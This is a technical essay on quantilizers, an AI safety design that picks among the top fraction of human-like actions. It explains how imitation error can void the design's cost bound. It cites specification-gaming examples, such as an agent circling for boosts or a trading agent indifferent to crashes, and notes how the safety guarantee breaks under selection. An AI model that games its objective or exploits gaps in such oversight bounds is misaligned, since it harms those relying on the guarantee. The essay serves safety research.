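# Why a quantilizer's cost bound needs likelihood-ratio guarantees on imitation error

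## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and about whose behaviour?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent. It ranks actions by how well they score on a stated goal, then picks at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution over actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The trusted distribution could be, for instance, the actions a human might take in the same situation. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, introduced the design in 2015. She presented it at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, in the paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

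Quantilizers address specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated goal while doing something its designers did not want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game drove in small circles to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved to be fast grew long legs and fell over. The abstract of Taylor's paper, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives a more worrying example, an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

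Nobody has deployed a quantilizer in a setting like that one, and LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* treats it more as a theoretical tool than as a design to build. Quantilizers are interesting mostly because of a theorem that bounds how much unforeseen harm they can do.

### The definition

An action is anything the system might output in a given situation, such as a trade, a paragraph of advice or a whole plan. The utility u(x) of an action x is its score on the designers' stated goal, averaged over the possible outcomes. The base distribution p assigns each action a probability, and the quantilizer selects from it. The number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the base distribution's probability that the quantilizer keeps.

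A quantilizer ranks actions from highest to lowest utility and keeps those at the top until their base probabilities add up to q. The sum usually passes q partway through an action, and that action keeps only the share of its probability that brings the total to exactly q. The quantilizer then samples from the kept actions in proportion to their remaining base probability, which makes each fully kept action 1/q times likelier than before.

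Suppose three actions, in descending order of utility, have base probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and let q be 0.1. The quantilizer keeps the top 0.1 of base probability, which includes all 0.05 from the first action and 0.05 of the second action's 0.15. It therefore chooses each of these actions with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and never chooses the third. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution p. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under p.

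The cost c(x) is the harm of action x that the utility function leaves out. We have to treat it as unknown, because designers who knew it would subtract it from the utility and would not need a quantilizer. A useful guarantee must therefore hold for every possible cost function, including the one an adversary would choose.

The theorem also assumes that the cost is non-negative. The cost can be defined as the amount by which an action's true value falls short of the value of doing nothing, or zero if there is no shortfall. It can also be defined as the amount by which the stated utility overestimates an action's true value. Under this second definition, a low expected cost under p means that the utility function is roughly right on average about ordinary actions, though it may be badly wrong about rare ones. Under either definition, an unforeseen benefit does not count as a negative cost.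 Much of what follows depends on this restriction.

### The cost bound

Write Q for the distribution from which the quantilizer finally samples, and E for an average under the distribution in the subscript. Taylor's cost bound is

E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c] / q.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every x. Actions above the cut-off have probability exactly p(x)/q, the action at the cut-off has at most that, and actions below it have zero. Because c(x) is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(x) preserves the inequality. Summing over all actions then shows that the quantilizer's expected cost, the sum of Q(x)c(x), is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, the sum of p(x)c(x). This bound holds for any non-negative cost function. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution,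 and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Suppose a human picks uniformly at random among 100 plans, one of which costs 100 and the rest nothing. The human's expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks uniformly at random among the ten plans with the highest utility. Its expected cost is 0 if the costly plan is not among the ten. If the costly plan is among them, the quantilizer picks it with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound. This second case is plausible, since a plan may well score high because it neglects something the utility function omits.

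In that example a maximizer might take the costly plan every time and incur a cost of 100, which is worse than the quantilizer but not dramatically so. The gap widens as the harmful action gets rarer. Suppose the human takes some disastrous action one time in a million, and its cost is a million, so the human's expected cost is again 1. A maximizer that settles on this action incurs a cost of a million, while the 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most one time in a hundred thousand and still has an expected cost of no more than 10.

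The same cap applies to good actions. If a human would choose an excellent plan one time in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most one time in a hundred, however highly the utility function ranks it. Designers who want to raise that limit have to lower q, which loosens the cost bound by the same factor.

The bound also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a system makes two choices in a row and keeps the top eighth of its options each time. Each choice becomes at most 8 times as likely, but a particular pair of choices can become 64 times as likely, and so can any harm that only the pair causes. If the harms of the two choices add up, the factor stays at 8, but often nobody can be sure that they do. A program that buys or sells one share a minute looks harmless minute by minute, yet its decisions over a long period, logged as ones and zeros, could in principle encode a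 dangerous piece of software. Ranking whole sequences and keeping the top eighth of those restores the factor of 8. Carey therefore treats a complete policy, the agent's way of acting throughout an episode, as the single "action" in tasks with many steps. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in some settings, including repeated games.

### Why no other rule does better

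Taylor proved that no rule with the same worst-case expected cost as the quantilizer has a higher expected utility, provided the designers know nothing about the cost except its expected value under the base distribution. Under that condition, no other rule can achieve the same expected utility with a factor smaller than 1/q.

Suppose a rule S guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times that of the base distribution p, whatever the cost function. Then S must give each action x a probability of at most p(x)/q. If it gave some action a more than p(a)/q, an adversary could set c(a) = 1/p(a) and make the cost of every other action zero. The base distribution's expected cost would then be 1, while that of S would be S(a)/p(a), which exceeds 1/q. The quantilizer makes the best use of these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until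 no probability is left.

If the base distribution gives an action zero probability, the cap on its probability is also zero, and a rule that takes it even occasionally has no limit on its expected cost. Carey applies this to a popular family of methods, which add a bonus to the utility for resembling the demonstrations and then take the action with the highest total. Such a method still picks a single action. Where actions form a continuum, as a robot's joint movements do, every action has probability zero under a smooth base distribution, so the method has no guaranteed minimum performance. The argument assumes that an adversary chooses the costs, and real costs are seldom that bad, but it shows that the worst case depends on the largest factor by which a rule raises the probability of any one action.

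### When unseen effects can also be good

The second step of the proof fails if c(x) can be negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Carey worked out how much of the guarantee still holds. In what he calls a robust reward problem, the true value of an action is its stated utility plus a hidden part that may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations.

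Suppose first that hidden benefits have a ceiling B. The quantilizer then has a weaker guarantee, that its average hidden effect is at least −k/q − B(1−q)/q. With B = 0 this is Taylor's bound again. To see why the extra term is needed, suppose 99 of the 100 plans each carry an unseen benefit of 5 and the last does an unseen harm of 595. The human's average hidden effect is still −1, because the benefits of the other plans offset most of the harm. But a 0.1-quantilizer that has the harmful plan among its ten averages 0.1 × (−595) + 0.9 × 5 = −55, compared with −10 in the earlier example.

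If hidden benefits have no ceiling but hidden harms have a floor, either plain maximizing or plain imitation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between the two, depending on how low the floor is and how large k is. If hidden effects have neither a ceiling nor a floor, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other rule takes at least one action more often than the human does and at least one less often. An adversary can assign an enormous harm to the first action and a matching benefit to the second, so that they cancel in the human's average but not in the rule's.

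The one-sided assumption seems fair for a narrow task in which accidents can do harm but rarely do great good. It is harder to defend for actions with lasting, complex consequences. If nearly everything a person does turns out decades later to have been very good or very bad, ordinary behaviour has a large expected cost that equally large benefits happen to offset. A quantilizer could multiply that cost and lose the benefits. MIRI mentions this as a second setting in which Taylor found that quantilizers perform poorly.

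A related limitation applies even when every cost is non-negative. The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is high when that cost is high. If people doing a certain job would cause a disaster one time in a thousand, then under the theorem a 0.01-quantilizer built on their behaviour could cause one with a probability of up to one in ten.

### Human behaviour and its stand-in

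This is the main reason for choosing human behaviour as the base distribution. We know roughly from experience how much harm people do in ordinary work, even though nobody could list all the harms in advance, and the theorem turns that knowledge into a limit on what the machine will do. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the utility function favours useful outcomes and the human distribution keeps strange strategies rare. For example, a system whose task is to reduce cancer rates might give a high score to a plan that kills the patients with some other illness first. Hardly any human researcher would propose that plan, and the cap keeps the quantilizer from proposing it much more often. The same reasoning covers an older worry about agents that settle for "good enough", which is that such an agent may meet its threshold by building a ruthless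 maximizer and handing it the job. If a human would almost never do that, a quantilizer will seldom do it either.

The human distribution γ gives the probability that the trusted human would take each action in the given situation. With γ as the base distribution, the cost bound is E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q. This guarantee makes the design attractive.

However, no one has γ. At best, we have a record of what people did, usually in other situations. We could ask a human for new answers each time and select among them (a later section considers how far that goes), but a 0.01-quantilizer would need about a hundred human attempts at a task for each one it carries out. The practical substitute is a model, γ̂, that learns from the record to act as the human would and can supply thousands of samples. We can then approximate the quantilizer by drawing 1/q samples from γ̂, scoring them, and taking the best.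 The chance that a given action appears among 1/q draws is at most 1/q times its probability in one draw, so the cap of 1/q and the cost bound still hold.

The literature on quantilizers mostly notes that the substitution matters without examining how much. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper cautions that the method depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution. Carey names two sources of error that could undo his theoretical guarantees in practice: the system has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained quantilizer only approximates the one in the theorem.

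His experiments give some idea of how such a system behaves. He took three simulated tasks, gave each a flawed stand-in for the real objective, and collected or borrowed recordings of people playing: 901 for a car that has to climb out of a valley, 3,835 for a one-legged hopping robot, and 380 for a pinball video game. The hopping robot's stand-in reward, for example, was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, while the true measure combined staying upright with moving ahead. Carey ranked the recordings by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to predict the player's moves in those recordings alone. (Here the selection comes before the imitation. A system that learns γ̂ first and selects afterwards reverses the order, and the errors of imitation then pass through the selection.)

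In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true measure than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which was trained to maximize the flawed reward and gamed it. With q = 0.01 the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a useful guarantee only for the pinball game, where the hidden effect could only be harmful, and quantilizing did not work best there. Carey ran each method from five random starting points and compared average scores. This is a sensible test of whether quantilizing is useful, but it could hardly detect the rare and very harmful actions that the cost bound is meant to limit.

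The substitution is routine with large language models, which already imitate human text. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) notes that a model such as GPT-3 can be regarded as a quantilizer over human writing, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt divides the probability of every text that begins with it by the probability of the prompt, just as selecting a top fraction divides by q. That probability is tiny for all but very short prompts, so the post concludes that the guarantee is very weak. Even this weak guarantee assumes that the model's text has the same distribution as human text.

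Without that assumption, the theorem still applies, because it holds for any base distribution whatever. But the base distribution is now γ̂, the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of the imitator's probability, and the bound becomes

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ̂[c] / q.

The right-hand side of the bound is now E_γ̂[c], the expected cost of a machine that resembles the human to some degree. Experience with people is evidence about E_γ[c], the human's own expected cost, and the proof doesn't connect the two. Carey's result for two-sided effects shows that connecting them requires further assumptions. If hidden effects may be good or bad without limit, an imitator that differs from the human at all has no guarantee, even before any selection. Non-negative costs leave more room for a guarantee. If the human's expected cost is low and the imitator has learned the human's behaviour well by the usual measures,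 what follows about the cost of a quantilizer that samples from γ̂?

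## What do standard imitation guarantees bound?

How well an imitator has learned the human's behaviour depends on how we measure the distance between γ̂ and γ. Theorists of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, mostly use four measures. We can compare them using an example with two actions. Suppose a clerk has a 0.99 probability of checking an invoice before paying it and a 0.01 probability of paying it unchecked. An imitator that has learned from the clerk's record gives these actions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

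### Four distances between human and imitator

| Measure | Definition | Value for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | sum of γ(x) log[γ(x)/γ̂(x)] | 0.025 |
| Reverse KL | sum of γ̂(x) log[γ̂(x)/γ(x)] | 0.041 |
| Total variation (TV) | half the sum of the absolute differences between γ(x) and γ̂(x) | 0.040 |
| Squared Hellinger distance (h²) | sum of (√γ(x) − √γ̂(x))² | 0.016 |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed here with natural logarithms. Forward KL averages the log of the human-to-imitator probability ratio over the human's actions, giving 0.99 × log(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.05) = 0.041 − 0.016 = 0.025. Reverse KL averages the log of the imitator-to-human ratio over the imitator's actions, giving 0.95 × log(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.01) = −0.039 + 0.080 = 0.041.

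The imitator pays unchecked five times as often as the clerk does. In forward KL that error has a weight of only 0.01, because the clerk seldom acts that way, and its term is negative. The total is positive only because the imitator also checks invoices slightly too seldom. In reverse KL the same fivefold error has a weight of 0.05 and dominates the sum. (A later section takes up what a small reverse KL is worth.)

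Total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of actions, which here is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, for paying unchecked. The Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities, which makes it more sensitive to rare actions. Unchecked payments contribute 97% of the sum of 0.016. Some definitions halve this sum.

The square of the total variation is at most h², and h² is at most the forward KL, so an imitator with a small forward KL is also close to the human by the other two measures. The reverse does not hold. If the imitator never does something that the human does one time in a thousand, the forward KL is infinite, even though the total variation may be as low as 0.001.

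### What log loss teaches an imitator

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the human's action from the situation. The usual training objective is log loss, the average of −log γ̂(xᵢ) over the recorded actions x₁ to xₙ. It is low when the imitator γ̂ assigns high probability to the actions the human took.

In a long record each action x appears in a share of the entries close to γ(x), so the average approaches the sum of γ(x) × (−log γ̂(x)). Adding and subtracting log γ(x) inside that sum splits it in two:

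expected log loss = sum of γ(x) × (−log γ(x)) + sum of γ(x) log[γ(x)/γ̂(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how unpredictable the human is and doesn't depend on the imitator. The second part is the forward KL. Training that lowers the expected log loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount. For the clerk, the imitator's expected log loss is 0.081 and the entropy is 0.056, so the forward KL is 0.025, as shown in the table.

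The derivation also explains why log loss penalizes an imitator more for underestimating an action's probability than for overestimating it. The loss is computed only on the human's recorded actions, so an action the human never took affects it only indirectly, by using up probability that the imitator could have given to the others. If the imitator puts 1% of its probability on things no human would do, its log loss rises by only about 0.01. Suppose instead that the human takes some action one time in a million and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. The forward KL is then about 0.001. If we swap the two figures, so that the imitator takes the action a thousand times too rarely, the KL is about 0.006, and it grows without limit as the imitator's probability falls towards zero.

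The same reasoning covers tasks with many steps, where the "action" that a quantilizer ranks may be a whole sequence. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of the human's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the environment's terms are the same for every candidate imitator. Minimizing the total log loss over the steps therefore fits the distribution over whole sequences, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out. Developers pretrain language models with this objective, treating each token as a step.

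Adversarial imitation replaces the log loss with a second network, the judge. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the judge learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from the human's, and the imitator learns to produce behaviour that the judge can't tell apart from the human's. The method matches how often each combination of situation and action occurs over a run, but only as far as the judge can detect a difference. It requires a known model of the environment or the chance to act in it, and rare differences are hard for the judge to detect. Even a perfect judge, shown single actions from the clerk and the imitator equally often, identifies the source correctly only 52% of the time (one half plus half the total variation).

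### From counting mistakes to whole sequences

The older guarantees depend on how often the imitator makes mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts from a theorem that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose the imitator disagrees with the human on a fraction ε of steps, in the situations that the human reaches, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total cost then exceeds the human's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it can take the imitator into situations absent from the record, where every remaining step may add cost. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the excess can reach 10, out of a maximum total cost of 100.

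In their remedy, DAgger, the imitator acts, the human says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. Here ε measures disagreement in the situations the imitator itself reaches. If one wrong step adds at most u to the total cost when the human takes over afterwards, the imitator's excess cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, this bound is 0.5 instead of 10.

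When a human always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the imitator disagrees with them equals the total variation at that step. The chance of disagreement is a poor measure of imitation error for a human whose actions vary, because even a perfect copy of the clerk, acting independently, would disagree with the clerk on about 2% of invoices. This matters for quantilizers because they can select between actions only if the human might act in several ways.

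Foster and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the Hellinger distance between whole sequences. They assume that the developer picks the imitator with the lowest log loss from a class of K candidate models, and that one of the candidates is exactly the human distribution. After n independent demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h²(γ, γ̂) ≤ 2 log(K/δ)/n.

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0034, so the total variation is at most 0.058. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Real models have continuous parameters rather than a list of candidates, so a measure of the class's complexity replaces log K. For certain simple models with d parameters, h² shrinks roughly as d/n. Sequence length doesn't appear in the bound, though longer tasks may need a richer class.

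The effect on performance depends on how much the human's behavior varies. Foster and colleagues assume that the total reward of a sequence lies between 0 and some R. If the human is deterministic, the imitator falls short of the human's expected reward by at most 4R × h², and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the human varies, it shrinks only as 1/√n, which is the relevant rate for a quantilizer. They show that no algorithm improves on this slower rate in general, even if it can question the human during training. To do so, they construct problems with just three situations and two actions where every algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of a shortfall of that order.

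Their experiments support the claim about length. With a simulated walking figure and in an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same as tasks grew longer. It increased in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex model. But the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, which guaranteed that some candidate matched the expert exactly, and nobody can guarantee this when the expert is human.

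The bound is in Hellinger distance because log loss has no upper limit, and one action to which the imitator gives almost no probability can make forward KL very large. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) bounds forward KL itself by requiring every candidate model to give every action some minimum probability. The forward KL then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. For a finite set of situations and actions, the paper's imitator can be computed by counting how often the human took each action in a situation, adding one to every count, and dividing by the new total.

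Adding one to each count keeps forward KL finite, but it can also make the imitator far too likely to take a rare action. If the record contains 98 invoices, all of them checked, the imitator pays the next one unchecked with probability 1/100, even if the real clerk would do so one time in a million. This error adds very little to forward KL.

### When the assumptions do not hold

A class of models seldom contains an exact model of the human. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing log loss can then select a poor model. A candidate that matches the human almost everywhere but gives zero probability to one recorded action has infinite loss, so a much worse model may be selected instead. Even when no candidate's probabilities are near zero, the class may contain a model with h² = ε² while minimizing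 log loss selects one with h² on the order of ε²T, where T is the sequence length. For ε² = 0.0001 and a thousand tokens, that would be on the order of 0.1. Every objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness to some degree. Another estimator avoids it but requires too much computation to use in practice.

Foster and colleagues have a guarantee that doesn't depend on length even when no model in the class matches the human exactly. It requires some model in the class to be close to the human in a stricter sense, measured by chi-squared divergence. This is the average ratio of the human's probability to the model's, taken over the human's actions, minus one.

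With continuous actions, total variation can be large even when the imitator barely differs from the expert. If an expert always sets a robot's joint to exactly 0.3000 and the imitator sets it to 0.3001, the total variation between them is 1, its maximum. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore drop total variation and Hellinger distance and assume instead that costs are bounded and change only gradually with the robot's position and movement. Under these assumptions, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in use can still be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data, even in systems that damp disturbances by themselves. More complex imitators, such as those that commit to several movements at a time, can avoid this growth, and so can simple ones if the demonstrations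 are sufficiently spread out.

Many robotics systems round each movement to a point on a grid and predict that point. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, recover the usual rates for such systems if the environment is stable and the policies are smooth. (Their "quantization" is this rounding and is unrelated to quantilizers.) The rounding adds an error that more demonstrations do not remove. Text avoids this error because it already comes in discrete tokens.

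The recorded demonstrations may also be faulty. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman, Liu and colleagues suppose that at each step, noise replaces the expert's choice with some fixed probability, and that the learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without the noise. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if it knows exactly what the noise is like. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can query the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself.

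For a quantilizer, the importance of this result depends on where the noise comes from. The clerk's own slips are part of γ, so the human's expected cost already includes the harm they do. But a faithful imitator of the record will also reproduce transcription errors, which are not part of γ.

### What an imitator without selection can promise

When their assumptions hold, these theorems limit the cost of an imitator that acts on its samples as they come. Suppose every action costs between 0 and B. The imitator's expected cost minus the human's is the sum of (γ̂(x) − γ(x)) × c(x). Actions that the imitator takes less often than the human can only lower this sum. On the remaining actions c(x) is at most B, and the imitator's excess probability adds up to the total variation. Hence

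E_γ̂[c] ≤ E_γ[c] + B × TV(γ, γ̂).

If an unchecked payment costs 100 and a checked one costs nothing, the clerk's expected cost is 1 and the imitator's is 5. The difference equals the bound, 100 × 0.04. Cao and Xie state the result for tasks of T steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so T replaces B. Rohatgi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance instead of total variation, and find that an imitator's average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most h below the human's. With the earlier example's 10,000 demonstrations and B = 100, the imitator's expected cost is at most 5.8 above the human's.

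That guarantee is useful for ordinary costs but weak for disasters. The human from the previous section does something disastrous one time in a million, at a cost of a million, so their expected cost is 1. With a total variation of 0.058, the bound allows the imitator an expected cost of about 58,000. Using this bound to guarantee an excess below 1 would take about 34 trillion demonstrations.

A second inequality does better when the human's expected cost is low. For every action, γ̂(x) is at most 2γ(x) + 2(√γ̂(x) − √γ(x))², and multiplying by the cost and summing gives

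E_γ̂[c] ≤ 2E_γ[c] + 2B × h²(γ, γ̂).

Foster and colleagues use a lemma of this form in their proofs. They print the last term without its factor of 2, but the clerk is a counterexample to that version, which would cap the imitator's expected cost at 3.6 when it is actually 5. Because h² shrinks as 1/n even when the human varies, about 67 million demonstrations would now be enough to keep the imitator's expected cost within twice the human's plus 1.

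Both inequalities limit an average over everything the imitator does, not how many times more often it takes any particular action than the demonstrator does. But a quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of actions by utility, and the imitator's errors may be concentrated there.

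## How does a small imitation error become a large cost after selection?

An imitator can be very close to the human in total variation and forward KL and still take one action a million times as often as the human does. The resulting harm depends on the action's cost and how highly the utility function ranks it.

### One action in a billion

Suppose the human takes action x with probability one in a billion. Action x costs 100 million and every other action costs nothing, so the human's expected cost is 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that selects from the human distribution then has an expected cost of at most 0.1/0.01 = 10.

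The human takes action x with probability one billionth, and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001. The imitator keeps the human's other actions in the same proportions, but reduces each probability by about 0.1% to make room for x. The total variation distance is therefore 0.001, to within a billionth. In the forward KL divergence, x contributes a billionth times the log of one millionth, or about −0.00000001, and the other actions together contribute log(1/0.999), or about 0.001. The imitator is good by either measure, but the imitator-to-human probability ratio at x is a million.

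Now suppose x has the highest utility of all the actions. A quantilizer that selects from the imitator keeps the top 0.01 of the imitator's probability, and x makes up 0.001 of that 0.01. The quantilizer therefore picks x 10% of the time, and its expected cost is 10 million. If it selected from the human distribution instead, it would pick x one time in ten million, and its expected cost would be 10.

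The cost bound still holds for the imitator. The imitator's expected cost is 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000, and dividing by q gives a bound of 10 million. The imitation error raises the expected cost by a factor of a million, and selection raises it by a further factor of 100. The promised bound of 10 included only the factor of 100.

Developers would have little chance of noticing the error in the training loss. It raises the expected log loss by 0.001 per demonstration, and they cannot separate that increase from the rest of the loss, which is the entropy of the human distribution, because nobody knows what that entropy is.

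Average distances can also rank two imitators in the wrong order. Suppose that, apart from x, the human sends only two harmless letters, the first 55% of the time and the second 45%. A second imitator has the right probability for x but sends the two letters equally often. Its total variation distance from the human is 0.05, fifty times that of the first imitator, and its forward KL is about 0.005, five times as high. Yet a 0.01-quantilizer using the second imitator still has an expected cost of 10.

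### How much of the selection can errors fill?

The same arithmetic works for any set of actions. Let ε be the total probability that the imitator wrongly gives to actions the human practically never takes. The quantilizer's selected region has probability q under the imitator, and the quantilizer divides every probability in it by q. If ε is less than q and these actions all rank above the cut-off, they make up ε/q of the quantilizer's choices. If ε is at least q and they rank first, they make up all of its choices. Their share is therefore min(1, ε/q).

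The table applies this rule to the action x, with ε = 0.001. It also gives the share for the practical version, which takes the best of 1/q samples and picks x whenever x appears among them.

| q | Share of choices that are x | Share with the best of 1/q samples | Expected cost (exact quantilizer) | Cost bound for the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1 million | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.5% | 10 million | 10 |
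| 0.001 | 100% | 63% | 100 million | 100 |

In every row, the expected cost is a million times the bound because the imitator is a million times as likely as the human to take x. The gap narrows only when q falls below 0.001. By then the quantilizer already takes x every time, so lowering q further raises the bound but not the expected cost.

The last row also shows a loss of usefulness. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer could always choose an excellent plan that a human chooses one time in a thousand. But when x ranks just above that plan, x fills the whole selected region and the quantilizer never chooses the plan.

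Total variation does limit the damage to some extent. For any set of actions A, the imitator's probability is at most the human's plus the total variation. The quantilizer's probability is at most 1/q times the imitator's, so

Q(A) ≤ γ(A)/q + TV(γ, γ̂)/q.

The first term is the original theorem's bound, and the second covers imitation error. In the example, the second term and the quantilizer's actual probability of choosing x are both 0.1, so no general bound in terms of total variation can be better. An error that can affect 10% of choices may be tolerable when the worst possible cost is modest (a later section works out that case), but not when that cost is 100 million.

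Conditioning on a rare event causes the same trouble in other fields. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a cryptography paper, considers two outcome distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε, and an algorithm that keeps only the runs that meet a condition of probability p. For the two distributions to differ by δ among the kept runs, p must be at most ε/δ. In that setting ε is exponentially small, so the difference matters only if the condition is exponentially rare. For a quantilizer, much milder selection can be enough. If ε = 0.001, keeping one action in a hundred can produce a difference of 10%. *Relieving the post-selection problem by quantum singular value transformation* (2025) similarly concludes that when a quantum algorithm keeps only certain measurement outcomes, its multiplicative approximation error must be bounded as well as its additive error.

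With a million candidate models and 10,000 demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' bound in the previous section kept the squared Hellinger distance below 0.0034. That distance includes all the probability the imitator gives to actions the human never takes, so the imitator may take such actions up to 0.34% of the time. If these actions all rank at the top, they can make up about a third of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices.

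### Actions the human would never take

The example also works if the human never takes x and the imitator still takes it one time in a thousand. The total variation is then exactly 0.001 and the forward KL is log(1/0.999), still about 0.001, but the imitator-to-human ratio at x is infinite. Because x adds nothing to the human's expected cost, the cost bound is zero, while the quantilizer's expected cost is a tenth of the cost of x, which has no upper limit.

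*Imitation Learning as $f$-Divergence Minimization* (2019) points out that forward KL has "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". In the paper's example, an agent has to avoid a tree. When no available policy can match the demonstrations exactly, the policy with the lowest forward KL spreads its probability widely enough to cover them all, and it often crashes into the tree.

Some kinds of model cannot avoid errors of this type. In an appendix on why staying close to recorded behaviour is not a safety bound, *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) points out that a bell curve fitted to recorded robot movements gives some probability to every movement, including movements absent from the recordings. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a kind of model that controls robots.) A language model that converts scores into probabilities in the usual way also gives every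 token a probability above zero. The cost bound depends on how large these probabilities are relative to the human's.

We can seldom tell from the record whether the human's probability of x is zero or one in a billion. If it is one in a billion, a million demonstrations have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including x.

### Two small distances do not add up

A quantilizer stays fairly close to its imitator, and the imitator is very close to the human, but this doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer is fairly close to the human. Distances on a map do come with such a guarantee, called the triangle inequality. If one town is 3 km from a second, and the second is 4 km from a third, then the first and third are at most 7 km apart.

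KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a proposed policy and a trusted policy can both be as close as we like to the same base policy while the KL divergence of the proposed policy from the trusted one is infinite. Their proof uses biased coins. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, and the base coin, a model of the trusted one, lands heads one time in two thousand. The KL divergence of the trusted coin from the base coin is about 0.0005. If the proposed coin is an exact copy of the base coin, its divergence from the base coin is zero, but its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

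Training on demonstrations makes KL(γ‖γ̂) small, and the choice of q limits KL(Q‖γ̂). Designers want to limit KL(Q‖γ), but the coin example shows that limiting the other two is not enough. KL(Q‖γ) is also hard to check. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that developers can use demonstrations to evaluate the divergence of the expert from the learned policy, but not of the learned policy from the expert, because they don't have the expert's probabilities. The paper also acknowledges that small divergences from the expert may carry high costs.

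How badly the triangle inequality fails depends on the family of distributions. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* describes a milder failure, in which a developer updates a policy repeatedly and limits each update only relative to the previous version. When the policies are bell curves of fixed width and every update shifts the centre by the same amount, the divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of updates. If each update has a KL divergence of 0.001, the divergence after a hundred updates is 10, rather than the 0.1 that simple addition gives. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) proves a relaxed triangle inequality for bell curves, which other researchers have used to extend a safety guarantee from one update to several. Bell curves never have a probability density of exactly zero, which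 rules out the coin example, but a distribution over texts or plans has no such regular shape.

Even when KL(Q‖γ) is finite, it is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In the one-in-a-billion example, the 0.01-quantilizer's divergence is log 100, or 4.6, from the imitator and 6.0 from the human. The difference is only 1.4 because KL takes the logarithm of the millionfold ratio at x, which is 13.8, and multiplies it by Q(x), which is one tenth. Yet the expected cost is a million times higher than it should be.

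The triangle inequality for total variation gives almost no useful bound for a quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer discards 99% of its imitator's probability, so the total variation between the two can be as high as 0.99. Adding 0.001 for the imitation error gives a bound of 0.991, which is barely below 1, the maximum for any two distributions.

### Measuring the imitator and limiting the agent

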